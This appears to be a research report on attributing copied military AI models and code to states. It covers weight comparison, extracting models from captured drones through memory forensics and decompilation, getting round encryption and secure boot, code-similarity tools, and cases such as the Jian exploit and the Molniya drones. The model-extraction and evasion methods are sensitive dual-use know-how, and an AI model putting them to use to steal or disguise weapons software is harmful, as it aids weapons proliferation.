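# Forensic Attribution of Copied Military AI Code and Weights to States

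## What has to be shown, and what is compared

Forensic attribution of copied military AI aims to establish whether one country's military system contains code or a trained model from another country's, how it got there, and whether a state is responsible. Most of these systems are small programs that run on a drone or missile and pick out vehicles, buildings or people in camera images. An enemy can recover such a weapon if it crashes without exploding, and intruders may be able to reach the servers where developers keep the models. Both sides also use the same free public software, so two programs can resemble each other for different reasons, some of them innocent. Most methods for telling these reasons apart come from civilian work on software and on language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots), and they only partly apply to weapons.

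### Three claims in one accusation

To say "They stole our targeting AI" is to claim that the system contains copied material, that someone took the material by a particular route, and that a particular state is responsible. Evidence for any one of these claims does little to support the other two.

Investigators establish copying by comparing two objects, but a comparison can show that two models are related without showing which was copied from the other. *Witness Overlap* (2026), a study of language models, treats which model came first as a separate problem from whether they are related, and its method needs a third model of the same family to determine the order. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a test that separates a model's descendants from independently trained look-alikes, but the test does not establish who owned the original or which model descends from which. An accused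 state could therefore concede the relationship and reply that the accuser did the copying. To answer that, the accuser would need evidence beyond a similarity score, such as dated records from before the dispute.

Even a perfect match between two models does not show how the copy was obtained. It could have come through a hacked server, a bribed engineer, a captured drone or a licence. To tell which, investigators need server logs, contracts, and a list of which weapons went missing, when, and with what software aboard. In drone hardware, Russia's Geran is plainly a version of the Iranian Shahed, and Russia paid for the right to make it. *From Shahed to Geran*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the $1.75 billion deal that authorised Russian production. The Iranian drone's engine, by contrast, is a reverse-engineered clone of a German one.

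Responsibility depends on which people and institutions gave the order, paid for the work and received the result. US agencies distinguished between the companies' conduct and state direction when they accused Chinese companies of training on American models' answers. In CyberScoop's account of the accusation, Beijing's leaders tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it.

In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) make finer distinctions for civilian models. They separate which organisation released a model, what its weights were derived from, where its data came from, which other models influenced its training, who controls the running system, and how it behaves. They warn against inferring one of these from another, and that warning matters even more when the inference leads to accusing a government.

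### The parts of a target recogniser

The Russian V2U attack drone is a convenient example. According to Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, it carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer module, on a board from the Chinese firm Leetop, and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a public object detector that the drone's makers trained further. Bondar gives the board's model as A603, but Ukrainian military intelligence, quoted by Hubina (2025) in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, gives A203. Such a drone need not carry much else. A Ukrainian specialist quoted by TechRadar found only a camera and a computer in a recovered Molniya, another Russian drone.

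The camera delivers each frame as a grid of numbers. Ordinary program code resizes the frame, passes it to the model, and turns the model's output ("vehicle, upper left, 87 percent") into steering commands. People write this code in a readable programming language, but the drone usually carries it as a binary, the machine code that the processor runs.

The model itself has two components, its architecture and its weights. The architecture is the arrangement of layers through which the numbers pass. Anyone can download the YOLO architectures, so finding the same one in two weapons is very little evidence of copying. The weights are the numbers set by training, and a small detector has millions of them. RAND, an American research organisation, describes them as the "learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities of an AI model". The training data, thousands of images on which someone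 has marked the targets, stay with the developer because the finished model runs without them. An investigator who suspects the images were stolen will therefore usually have to look for their effects on the model.

Developers rarely put a model on a drone in the form they trained. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) describes the usual steps for a civilian fruit detector on a Jetson. The developers train the model in PyTorch, a programming toolkit, and save its weights in a checkpoint file. They export the checkpoint to ONNX, a format for exchanging models between toolkits. Nvidia's TensorRT software then compiles the ONNX file into an "engine", a file fitted to the particular chip that uses 32-, 16- or 8-bit numbers. The developers build each engine on the machine that will run it and measure its accuracy again, because it may not compute exactly what the checkpoint did.

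An investigator may have to compare a clean 32-bit checkpoint from the accuser's archive with a compiled 8-bit file from a wreck. The compiled file is tiny. *SBP-YOLO* (2025), which detects potholes and speed bumps for cars, takes up 6.18 megabytes at 16 bits and 5.24 at 8 bits. Halving the bits per weight shrank the file by only 15 percent, which suggests that much of a compiled file is something other than 8-bit weights, and that an investigator has to extract the weights before comparing them.

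### Training, with two weights

Suppose a model small enough to follow by hand has one input, x, and two weights, a and b, and its answer is a × b × x. In every training example, the right answer is 12 times the input. Training begins with random values for a and b. The training program feeds in an example, measures the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats until the error is gone.

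Small steps of this kind take starting weights of 0.75 and 2.75 to 3 and 4, and starting weights of 5.7 and 0.7 to 6 and 2. Both models multiply by 12, so no test of their answers could distinguish them, but their weights differ because their random starts differed. The final weights also keep a trace of the start, because training this model in very small steps keeps the difference between the squares of the two weights constant. In the first model, that difference is 7 both at the start (2.75² − 0.75²) and at the end (4² − 3²). Two separate runs could arrive at nearly the same two weights by luck, but they practically cannot agree closely, weight by weight, across millions of weights, which is why matching weights are such strong evidence of copying.

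Fine-tuning continues training from finished weights on new data. If the outputs in the new examples are 13 times the inputs, the model with weights 3 and 4 moves to about 3.16 and 4.12. Its behavior changes, but its weights stay close to the original ones. Military models are fine-tuned repeatedly. Bondar describes a Russian product, Mushtra-E, that retrains drone vision models on the user's own imagery, in one version with units in the field. The model that investigators recover from a wreck may be several retrainings removed from the one its makers started with.

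Distillation copies a model's abilities without using its weights. A new model, the student, starts with random weights, say 5 and 1, and trains on the answers of the original model, the teacher, whose weights are 3 and 4. The student ends up able to do everything the teacher can, but with different weights, about 5.38 and 2.23.

Quantization rounds the weights so that they take less memory. In the toy case, rounding 3.16 and 4.12 to whole numbers gives 3 and 4, which removes every sign of the fine-tuning and makes the model multiply by 12 where it should multiply by 13. Real rounding is finer, since 8 bits allow 256 values, but it still introduces errors. The 8-bit version of *SBP-YOLO* ran slightly faster than the 16-bit one (6.42 milliseconds per image against 7.17) but often missed objects.

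A thief who has the model with weights 3 and 4 can double the first weight and halve the second. This gives 6 and 2, exactly like the independent model, without any training or change in behaviour. Comparing the two lists of weights directly is therefore not enough.

### Six explanations for a resemblance

Accusers usually have stolen weights in mind, where someone copies the checkpoint from the developer's machines and deploys it, perhaps after fine-tuning. The suspect's weights would then resemble the private original far more closely than separately trained models resemble each other, including in features that no public model has.

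A thief may instead take code or training data and train a new model. The new model's weights would show a separate start. If code was stolen, the new program would repeat private routines and their bugs. If data was stolen, the model would repeat errors found only in the private labels.

A copier who captures hardware gets what was on the device if it is readable, but it may not be. *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, from Euromaidan Press, reports that Russian forces took apart a Hornet, a US-made strike drone that Ukraine flies, without obtaining the software that makes it work. If a copier did extract a model this way, the copy's weights should match the rounded, compiled version on the lost weapon, and the copy could not be older than the loss.

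The evidence for distillation would be that two models agree in their answers, including their mistakes, more than common public data explain, even though their weights are unrelated. Ideally, the original developer would also have records of mass querying. Distillation suits language models that the public can query online, and in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reports its use on such models. A drone's detector cannot be queried online, so a distiller would presumably need a working captured unit to feed with images. Chang and colleagues count formal distillation as descent of the weights. This report uses a stricter definition, under which a derived model is one whose weights started from another model's weights, so a distilled student does not qualify.

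Two military models may be similar because both descend from the same public model, and this is probably the explanation most likely to embarrass an accuser. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested public detectors on military targets. One of them, D-FINE DETR, had been trained only on MS COCO, a public photograph collection, and still did relatively well. Further training on civilian drone footage modestly improved results on views from the air but worsened them on views from the ground, and the study concludes that training on military imagery remains crucial. It is therefore sensible for any army to download public weights and fine-tune them on its own images. Two armies that start from the same public weights will have related models even if neither took anything from the other. Civilian models also share ancestry across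 borders. Of 46 models in Nvidia's Nemotron family that Chang and colleagues examined, 27 openly descend from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

To separate this case from theft, investigators compare both models with the public one and check whether the suspect also contains the accuser's later private changes. Suppose the toy model with weights 3 and 4 is public. One army wants an output of 13 and moves the weights to 3.16 and 4.12; another wants 11 and moves them to 2.84 and 3.88. Both models stay close to the public one, but on opposite sides of it. In real language models, *Witness Overlap* reports, separate fine-tunings of one parent often change the weights in only weakly related directions, which should help investigators distinguish independent work from copying. It is less certain that this holds equally well for two small detectors trained on pictures of the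 same tanks, since similar data could change both sets of weights in similar ways.

The remaining possibility is independent development, in which the second party trains from a fresh random start without the first party's weights, private code, private data or model outputs. Similar requirements produce similar systems, so a developer can arrive at an automatic target recogniser without espionage. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. They include requests for sensing and targeting tools, often from commercial firms and on schedules of three to six months. Similar function is therefore weak evidence of copying, and similar appearance is weaker still. Euromaidan Press' *Russia shows new drone that looks like Ukraine's AI-guided Sting interceptor* reports that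 the two drones are alike in appearance and concept, but that analysts doubt the Russian drone's AI can match the Ukrainian one's. Evidence of independence would be weights that agree no more than those of unrelated models, along with the developer's saved checkpoints from the random start onwards.

Comparing models by their behaviour can wrongly suggest that one derives from another. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) applied an earlier test, which counts matching words in two models' outputs, to a pair of research language models from the Pythia family. The test indicated that the two were not independent, although they came from separate training runs on closely similar text. Chang and colleagues found a milder form of the problem. Among the 100 models closest in behaviour to the Nemotrons that Nvidia built on its own weights, Qwen models made up 20.4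 percent, against 14.9 percent of the whole catalogue. When the study compared weights instead, using a smaller catalogue, the excess vanished (11.9 percent against 12.0). Training data generated by Qwen models could explain why the two results differ, but the study cannot rule out that the difference comes from the catalogues and methods used.

### The public record

No government appears to have publicly proved, by comparing weights, that a fielded military model is a copy of another country's. Five English-language web and news searches in early December 2026 found no such case. This was a limited check, but a proven case would have been hard to miss. In the closest case, Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that Ukrainian specialists read the software of an unencrypted Molniya module and worked out which kinds of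 object it could recognise. That finding does not show where the model came from.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence about how often copying happens. A government that announced a match would reveal that it can read the code or weights in the other side's weapons, and it would have to disclose something about its own model to let outsiders check the result. It might well prefer to keep both secret.

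## Recovering software and models from captured equipment

Before investigators can compare a suspect model with the original, they have to extract it from the weapon. The weapon's computer must survive the crash and its storage must be readable, but the weapon's makers can do a lot to make the storage unreadable. Researchers have recovered models almost perfectly in the laboratory, but mostly from computers and file formats unlike a drone's.

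### From the wreck to a verified copy

A drone that crashes without exploding still carries its warhead, so bomb technicians have to deal with it first. Its makers may also have prepared for its capture. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says that the autonomous version of Russia's Molniya has a separate detonation circuit. According to his account in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected*, opening the top cover triggers the circuit, which destroys the drone before anyone can examine it. Ukrainian officials have shown reporters two wrecks with the computers still inside, so either technicians can get past this circuit or some of the drones lack it.

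The chain of custody should begin where the drone landed, with photographs of the wreck in place, the serial numbers, and the name of each person who took charge of it. These records matter more here than in most criminal cases because the accuser usually holds both the wreck and the original model. It could have copied the model onto the drone, and the accused state can be expected to say so. Inviting an outside expert to watch the drone being opened would answer that charge better than the accuser's own records.

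Examiners next remove the storage and attach it through a write blocker, a device that lets them read a drive without changing it. They copy every block, including space that deleted files once occupied. The smaller Nvidia Jetson Orin modules have no built-in main storage, so the software sits on a separate drive plugged into the carrier board. A recovery team that takes only the module could leave the software behind.

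The examiners then compute a hash of the copy, a short string that changes completely if even one bit of the copy changes. If the hash is the same a year later, nobody has altered the copy since the first hash, though someone may have altered it before then. Examiners can also use hashes to quickly set aside standard libraries and unmodified public weights, because a file with the same hash as a public download is that download. Two compiled engines with different hashes may still come from the same model, because two builds of one model need not be identical.

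### Reading memory

A computer's working memory empties soon after the power fails, so a drone that has lain in a field overnight has none of it left. Examiners can, however, start the recovered computer on a bench with a duplicate of its storage, wait for it to load the model, and then copy the memory. They should use a duplicate in case the software erases itself on starting. The tutorial *Memory Forensics on ML Processes* uses two free tools, LiME to copy a Linux computer's memory and Volatility3 to find a PyTorch model in the copy.

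The best measurements come from *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024). A graphics chip holds a model's weights as one long run of numbers, with nothing to mark where a layer begins or ends. Only the main memory has that information. The paper's tool, AiP, therefore finds the model's top-level object in the main memory, follows its pointers to the individual layers, and uses each layer's recorded shape and address to extract that layer's weights from the chip. It then rebuilds the model on the investigator's machine.

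AiP recovered every weight of all 30 models, the largest of which had 94.6 million, and the rebuilt models scored exactly as they had before recovery. The PyTorch models took between 74 seconds and 11 minutes each, and the slowest TensorFlow model took almost six hours. The 30 models were essentially five designs run under six software versions, so the sample is less varied than the count suggests.

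A more serious limitation for weapons is that AiP searches a running program for PyTorch or TensorFlow data structures, which a drone running a compiled engine would not have in memory. A drone built in a hurry might well run its model in PyTorch, and the method should then largely carry over, although Oygenblik and colleagues tested it on a desktop machine with separate graphics memory, whereas a Jetson's processor and graphics chip share memory.

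ZEN, a later tool from the same group, also recovers the program code around the model. The worked example in *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) is a drone vision model with 9.3 million weights. ZEN recovered 59,054 functions from the system's memory, picked out the 342 that belonged to the model, and identified the model as a modified YOLOv5. This was a research model trained on public aerial images, so the example did not involve an actual weapon.

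ZEN matched all 21 test models to the right base model, but each one's base was among the seven in ZEN's library. The test therefore does not show how often ZEN would wrongly match an unrelated model to one of the seven. ZEN also does not compare the values of the weights. For example, it classified Llama 3 as a customised Llama 2, although Meta trained Llama 3 separately. A match of this kind is evidence about whose design and code the makers started from, but it does not establish that the suspect is a derived model.

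### What the files contain, and what compiling removes

On a readable drive, examiners may find the model by its file name, since PyTorch checkpoints usually end in ".pt", exchange files in ".onnx" and Nvidia's compiled files in ".engine". A checkpoint is the most useful of these. Recent versions of YOLOv5's training program save the weights together with the class list (the names of the object types that the model can report), the date, and the training settings, which include the name of the weights file that training started from. If that file is public, the two models may resemble each other because both were trained from it. Anyone can edit these saved details, so examiners can use them to decide what to check, but they prove little alone.

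The class list alone can show that a COCO-trained detector has had further training. The COCO photographs cover 80 categories of object, so a detector trained only on them could not report any other category. The list does not show how well the model recognises an object or what the drone does after recognising it. To find out what the drone does, examiners have to read the code that turns detections into steering commands.

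Most of the libraries on the drive will be public, but their version numbers help date the installed software, which cannot be older than its newest library.

Compiling a model for an embedded computer removes much of this. The compiled program does not need the settings used only in training, such as how far each step moved the weights, and Wu, Kim and colleagues note in *DnD* that these cannot be recovered from it. Developers often strip out function names too. The compiler also rearranges the weights in memory to suit the processor, merges neighbouring operations, and may round the weights.

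Merging weights can destroy evidence of copying. For the toy model that multiplies its input by 3 and then by 4, a compiler could multiply the two weights in advance and store only 12. It would store the same 12 for the independent model with weights 6 and 2. Real networks lose much less, because most of their layers are separated by a step that prevents merging. But compilers routinely fold the scaling numbers that follow a layer into the layer's own weights, so an accuser would have to merge the original checkpoint in the same way before comparing it with the recovered file.

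### Recovering a model from a compiled program

Ordinary decompilers, which turn machine code back into something like source code, produce long loops of arithmetic from a compiled model and do not reveal its layers. Two research tools from 2022 do better by relying on the fact that a given type of layer performs the same mathematics whichever compiler is used.

Wu and colleagues built DnD, a tool that works out a formula for each part of the program and looks it up in a collection of formulas for known layer types. It recovered three small models perfectly from programs for Arm and Intel-type processors and extracted another from a real microcontroller.

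*Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes BTD, a tool that rebuilds neural networks from compiled programs. BTD uses a trained classifier to guess which type of layer each function implements, runs the program to find how the layers connect, and then traces the arithmetic to locate the weights and work out their order. In tests, it processed 65 programs in 60 hours and identified the layer types with 98 to 100 percent accuracy. Nearly all the rebuilt models gave the same answers as the originals, with the same confidence, on every test input.

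The exceptions were builds of one model, ResNet18. In the worse case, BTD misplaced about 73,000 of 11.7 million weights, or 0.6 percent, and the rebuilt model behaved like the original only after the researchers used the original to correct its weights. An accuser must never do this, because using its own model to correct the suspect's would create the match it is testing for. But a copy with 0.6 percent of its weights wrong may be useless for running and still accurate enough for comparing weights.

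DnD supports the type of Arm processor in a Jetson, but the target recogniser would normally run on the graphics chip, and neither DnD nor BTD supports graphics chips. Liu and colleagues explain that Nvidia has published only part of the information about its chips that a decompiler would need. BTD also lacks support for four integer operations of the sort an 8-bit model may use.

Later work has filled some of the gaps. *NeuroDeX* (2025) raises the number of test programs to 96 and includes quantized models. In *NeuroScope*, Wu, Zou and colleagues recovered a model built with a closed-source compiler, which is encouraging because Nvidia's TensorRT is also closed-source. But according to *NeuroDeX*, NeuroScope supports only 12 types of operation, and both NeuroScope and DnD fail on programs that the compiler has optimised. Deliberately disguising a program would make recovery harder still.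 DnD assumes no disguise, and Liu and colleagues expect that scrambling the code or the stored weights would probably hinder BTD.

Nobody seems to have published a recovery rate for TensorRT engines taken from wrecks. Examiners who cannot extract the weights can still try to run the file on a matching Jetson with the same version of TensorRT, feed it images and record the outputs. They would then at least be able to compare its behaviour with that of other models.

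### What encryption and secure boot prevent

A copy of an encrypted drive is useless without the key. Encryption is awkward for the makers of an autonomous weapon, though, because the computer has to start with nobody there to type a password. They can lock the key inside the processor, but then the enemy captures it along with the drone. Alternatively, the launch crew can load the key into memory before take-off, where it will be lost when the power fails.

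If the key is on board, investigators may be able to get round the encryption by reading the system's memory. The system has to decrypt the model to use it, so, as the ZEN researchers point out, the weights and code are readable in memory once loaded. This fails if the chip also encrypts the memory or keeps the model in a secure enclave, an area that other software cannot read. Some software also detects attempts to analyse it while it runs. *AI Psychiatry* cites a survey of mobile apps in which roughly a third of the models had protection of that kind.

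With secure boot, the processor checks the start-up software for the maker's digital signature when the power comes on, and runs only signed software. Examiners can still read an unencrypted drive, but they cannot start the computer with their own tools, including a tool for copying memory. In a well-designed system, the processor also releases the encryption key only to signed software, so moving an encrypted drive to another computer does not help. Examiners then need a flaw in the maker's software or a physical attack on the chip. Nvidia's Jetsons support both secure boot and drive encryption, but the buyer has to set them up.

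### The drones over Zaporizhzhia

The makers of at least one Russian drone apparently left its computer module unencrypted. Ukraine says that Russia began testing autonomous Molniya drones over the city of Zaporizhzhia in May 2026. On 6 July, one exploded near a petrol station and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises what Ukrainian officials and forensic examiners told New York Times reporters. The drones had cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin modules but no antennas, and the group of about six that included the fatal one sent out no radio signals. Experts found terrain images on the unencrypted module, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing what kinds of target it had learned to recognise and attack.

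The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports from the same investigation that the system had been trained to recognise propane tanks. Examiners think that operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station and that it chose its final target there on its own. The drone failed to get round a neighbouring building and never reached the tanks.

If "propane tank" was on the class list, the model was not an off-the-shelf COCO detector, because COCO has no such category. Someone either trained the model on pictures of propane tanks or obtained it from someone who had. The public evidence does not show which. Neither outlet mentions any comparison of the weights with those of other models, though Ukraine could presumably make one because the module was unencrypted.

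It is also unclear which drone's module the examiners read. Meduza describes the unencrypted module as coming from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider says the modules were found in the wreckage of other drones. Meduza also notes that the newspaper's photographs do not show the wreck of the fatal drone. If the code came from another drone, it is good evidence of what this type of weapon looks for but weaker evidence of what the fatal drone was doing on 6 July. A published custody record would resolve the question. Nvidia recognised its module in the photographs, so outsiders have been able to check the hardware, but they have only the Ukrainian account of the code.

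### Parts without a model

For other captured weapons, the public evidence is mostly about hardware. Besides its American computer module and Chinese board, the V2U attack drone has a Sony image sensor and a relay from an Irish company. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* also describes a modem marked as Russian that had Chinese components inside and used a SIM card from a Ukrainian phone company. Judged by its parts alone, the drone could be attributed to any of several countries.

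The V2U's parts do not even establish how it is controlled. Bondar reports that intercepted examples lacked the components an operator would need, and cites this as evidence of autonomy, but Defence Blog reports that an operator can fly the drone through the modem. The two accounts may describe different versions. A missing antenna or a powerful computer is indirect evidence of what the software does, so examiners should prefer the software itself when they can read it.

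Defence Intelligence of Ukraine was suitably careful about the S-71M, a new Russian cruise missile. In August, it announced in *War&Sanctions* (2026) that it had found a Jetson Orin in the missile, which it said "may indicate" the use of AI. It did not report recovering any software.

Russia faced the same problem when it captured the Hornet, apparently without getting its software. Euromaidan Press reported this in May 2026, citing the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, but did not explain why the Russians failed. The software may have been encrypted or the hardware damaged in the crash. Russian engineers may also have recovered the software and kept quiet, which the Ukrainian side could not easily find out.

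Captured parts are much better evidence of supply routes than of authorship. The Insider reports that the S-71M's Nvidia module was made in March 2025, well after Western export restrictions began, so someone must have got it to Russia despite them. Nvidia denies selling these modules in Russia and says it cannot trace each one after resale. TechSpot describes smugglers who relabel Nvidia products as consumer gadgets and send them in small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, China, Singapore and Turkey. Investigators can follow serial numbers and invoices along such a route. But the same module has turned up in the Molniya, the V2U, the S-71M and the MS001, a variant of the Shahed. Anyone who buys one can load any model onto it, so the supply route does not show who wrote the software or trained the model.

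Capture also yields only models that a military sends into the field. A system that picks targets from satellite images at a headquarters, or a language model that helps staff officers plan, can stay on servers inside the state's network. To examine such a model, the accuser would need an insider or would have to break into the network. Otherwise, it could study only the answers the model gives to people outside.

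## Comparing code

Apart from the model, a drone's software is ordinary program code, which investigators have long compared in malware research and copyright suits. Comparing the code can show that one team had access to the other's program, and occasionally which team had it first. It cannot establish whether the weights are copies, because a thief can run stolen weights with new code.

### Matching the functions of two programs

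Examiners first remove code that both sides could have obtained elsewhere. This includes public libraries, which they identify by comparing the program with known copies, and automatically generated code. For example, many drones exchange messages in a public format called MAVLink. A free tool generates the code for it from a public list of message types, so two teams working independently can have thousands of identical lines.

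Next, they look for exact matches in what is left. Error messages, file names and tables of numbers usually survive compilation, and searching for them takes seconds. If a hastily built drone runs its control program as Python scripts, the examiners may have the source code, including the names and comments the programmers wrote.

Otherwise, they have to compare functions, the small routines that make up a program, in machine code. This is harder because the same source code produces different instructions on a different processor or with a different compiler. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DERED*, avoid this problem by sorting instructions into seven kinds, such as arithmetic, moving data and comparing values. For each function, their tool counts how often one kind follows another and records the counts in a seven-by-seven table. A neural network turns the table into an embedding,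 a list of numbers that should be similar for two versions of the same function. The tool treats two functions as a match if the similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.65.

Other tools compare functions by their control-flow graphs, in which each node is a block of instructions that always run together and each arrow is a possible jump from one block to another. Replacing an instruction with an equivalent one leaves the graph unchanged. Some recent tools train a neural network on these graphs and compare the resulting embeddings.

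In *EXHIB*, Fan, Won and colleagues (2026) tested nine tools on the same collections of functions. They scored each tool by AUC, the chance that it rates a true match above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best tool, HermesSim, which uses both graphs and embeddings, scored 0.99 when the processor, compiler and settings all varied. When searching a set of candidates, it ranked the matching function first 91 percent of the time. This fell to 61 percent in a harder test that combined different compilers with a switch between 32-bit and 64-bit code.

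A much simpler tool, FCatalog, compares raw bytes. It scored 0.99 when only the compiler version changed but 0.44, worse than guessing, when the processor changed. An accuser can avoid much of this difficulty by compiling its own source code for the suspect drone's processor before comparing.

These results should carry over fairly well to the ordinary code on a drone. The tests included firmware for small Arm chips, on which HermesSim scored at least 0.99, and a Jetson's main processor is also an Arm design. The tests did not cover code for graphics chips or very short functions. HermesSim scored 1.00 on disguised code, but the disguises did not include virtualisation, which translates a function into a private instruction set and is much harder to undo.

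One of the test collections contained programs that different people had written independently for the same programming contest problem. HermesSim scored 0.70 at matching these, and SAFE, the highest-scoring tool, scored 0.86. The ideal score for detecting copying is 0.5, because the tool should not match two programs merely because they do the same job. SAFE's score is a reason to be careful, since two armies' steering routines also do much the same job and could be matched without any copying. Fan and colleagues treat the low scores as a weakness, which they are for someone hunting for every version of a faulty routine.

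### A score before and after filtering

Suppose an accuser compares its program with the programs of two suspect drones, B and C. Each suspect program has 1,000 functions, and its score is the share of those functions that match a function in the accuser's program.

| | Drone B | Drone C |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that match | 820 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 |
| Score before filtering | 82% | 48% |
| Public functions removed | 800 (all matching) | 700 (300 matching) |
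| Private functions that match | 20 of 200 | 180 of 300 |
| Score after filtering | 10% | 60% |

Drone B looked like the copy only because its makers used the same public libraries as the accuser. Drone C's makers used mostly different libraries, but more than half of the drone's non-library code matches the accuser's.

This mistake is common in practice. Chang, Yang and colleagues call it "deceptive reuse" and give the example of two compression programs, minizip and lzbench, which resemble each other because both contain the public library bzip2. Their tool tries to recognise such cases from how central the shared code is in each program's network of function calls, and how closely it is connected to the functions that the program offers to others. When it reported that one program had really reused the other's code, it was right 97 percent of the time, against 77 and 85 percent for the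 two best older tools. (The paper's figure for the weakest tool, 19 percent, cannot be right for the test set it describes, which had nearly as many real cases as deceptive ones.)

The matches that remain after filtering differ in how strongly they indicate copying. Nearly every object detector produces overlapping boxes around the same vehicle, and most developers remove the duplicates with the same textbook algorithm. If half of all independent developers would have used that algorithm, finding it in the suspect program is only twice as probable under copying as under independent development, a likelihood ratio of two. The ratio is ten thousand for a steering constant that only one independent developer in ten thousand would have chosen.

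Rare bugs and unused functions are strong evidence of copying. Shared requirements can lead two teams to the same good solution, but they don't explain why both teams would write the same useless code. For example, a routine for a camera that the suspect drone has never carried would be hard to explain without copying, unless it came from a public source the examiners missed. Examiners should therefore search public code for each rare detail before relying on it.

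### The copyright test

US courts use a similar procedure, from the 1992 federal appeals court decision in *Computer Associates v. Altai*, to decide whether a program infringes copyright. A court first describes the original program at several levels of abstraction, from its overall purpose down to individual lines. At each level it filters out what copyright does not protect, including anything taken from the public domain or dictated by efficiency or the hardware. It then compares what remains with the suspected copy.

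This test does not establish whether a state copied code, as the facts of the case show. A programmer who left Computer Associates for Altai took source code along and used it for about 30 percent of a new program. After Altai found out, programmers who had not seen the code rewrote that part. The court found that the rewritten version did not infringe. An army that stole a program and had it thoroughly rewritten might pass the same test.

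Forensic examiners also need some of the material a court would filter out. A meaningless two-letter file name is too trivial for copyright to protect, but it can be excellent evidence of copying. US courts treat whether someone copied as a separate question from whether the copying was unlawful, and they accept shared errors as evidence of copying.

### How analysts traced Jian

The best public example of these methods concerns an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. This one gave an attacker full control of a Windows computer. The American defence company Lockheed Martin reported it to Microsoft in 2017, and Microsoft attributed it to the Chinese hacking group APT31. In *The Story of Jian*, Itkin and Cohen (2021) concluded that APT31 had copied it from the Equation Group, which is widely believed to be a unit of the US National Security Agency.

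The two analysts, from the security company Check Point, named the Chinese exploit Jian. They had noticed an unusual table of numbers in it, so they searched for other files with the same table. They found two, both from a collection of Equation Group tools published by unknown hackers calling themselves the Shadow Brokers. One, EpMe, exploited the same Windows flaw as Jian.

The shared flaw alone proved little, because two groups can discover the same flaw independently. But both exploits also build a set of fake objects in memory and, apart from one addition at the end, place them at the same positions, although other positions would have worked equally well. Both use the same window name ("h"), screen coordinates, print job number, and two-character string for a printer driver. Colleagues who read Chinese, Korean and Japanese told the analysts that the string is meaningless in all three.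 Itkin and Cohen rebuilt EpMe with different values and it still worked, so the flaw had not forced both groups to choose the same ones.

An unknown third program could have been the source of both. The analysts looked for one, found nothing, and considered it unlikely.

They then had to work out who had copied whom. Jian contains code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. This code has a purpose in the Equation Group's tools, because EpMe shares a module with another exploit that does work on Windows 2000. APT31 had no known use for the code and apparently left it in without understanding it.

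Someone had also started renumbering the Windows service packs in Jian so that 0 would mean "invalid", but had stopped halfway. The value 0 therefore meant both "invalid" and a real version of Windows, so one part of the program could pick the wrong settings. A developer starting from scratch would be unlikely to make this mistake, but someone afraid of breaking another group's code might. Jian also contains a debugging message about an "overflow", although the flaw it exploits is not an overflow.

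The dates also fit copying from the Equation Group to APT31, since the Equation Group's files date from 2013 and the earliest timestamp in Jian is from October 2014. Anyone can alter a timestamp, so the leftover code is stronger evidence of direction. Microsoft described the Chinese exploit on 27 March 2017, before the Shadow Brokers published EpMe on 14 April, so APT31 cannot have copied EpMe from that publication.

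Itkin and Cohen could not tell from the code how APT31 obtained the exploit. They argue that APT31 had the actual files, in both 32-bit and 64-bit versions, and suggest three possible routes. The Equation Group might have used the exploit against a Chinese target, or on someone else's network that the Chinese were watching, or APT31 might have broken into the Equation Group's own servers. The link to APT31 was based on Microsoft's attribution and the wrapper around the exploit, not on the copied code. The analysts otherwise found that wrapper only in malware from Chinese groups.

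### One iPhone exploit kit, three users

One case shows what code looks like when someone has the source and keeps developing it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits. Two of them used flaws already known from Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered on its own employees' phones in 2023.

Kaspersky did not at first conclude that the two were related. As its researcher Boris Larin told the company's press office, "shared vulnerabilities alone don't prove shared authorship". The flaws had been public for some time, and other researchers had written exploits for them without seeing the Triangulation code. After the company examined the program files, Kaspersky's *Coruna* reported that one exploit was an updated version of the one from 2023.

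The most informative detail was again useless code. The exploit checks for iOS 17.2 and for Apple processors released in late 2023, even though Apple had fixed the flaws it relies on earlier, in a test version of iOS 16.5. The checks are useful only in the kit's newer exploits. Kaspersky infers that all the kit's kernel exploits share source code, and that checks added for the newer ones were included in the old one when someone recompiled it. While the useless code in Jian suggested a copier who did not understand the program, in Coruna it suggests someone who had the source code. That could be the original developers, as Larin believes, or a buyer who took over their work.

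Knowing where the code came from would not have identified its users. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the same kit used by a surveillance company's customer, then by a suspected Russian espionage group attacking Ukrainians, and finally by criminals operating from China. Comments in the exploits are in native English, while the program that the criminals used them to install writes its log messages in Chinese. Google does not know how the kit passed between these users but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. If a similar market exists for military software, two armies could have the same private code without either having taken it from the other.

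### Recognising programmers by their style

Programmers have habits, such as how they name things, arrange loops and divide work among functions. In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (2015), Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used these habits to identify who wrote entries to a Google programming contest. Their classifier picked the right author out of 1,600 in 94 percent of cases.

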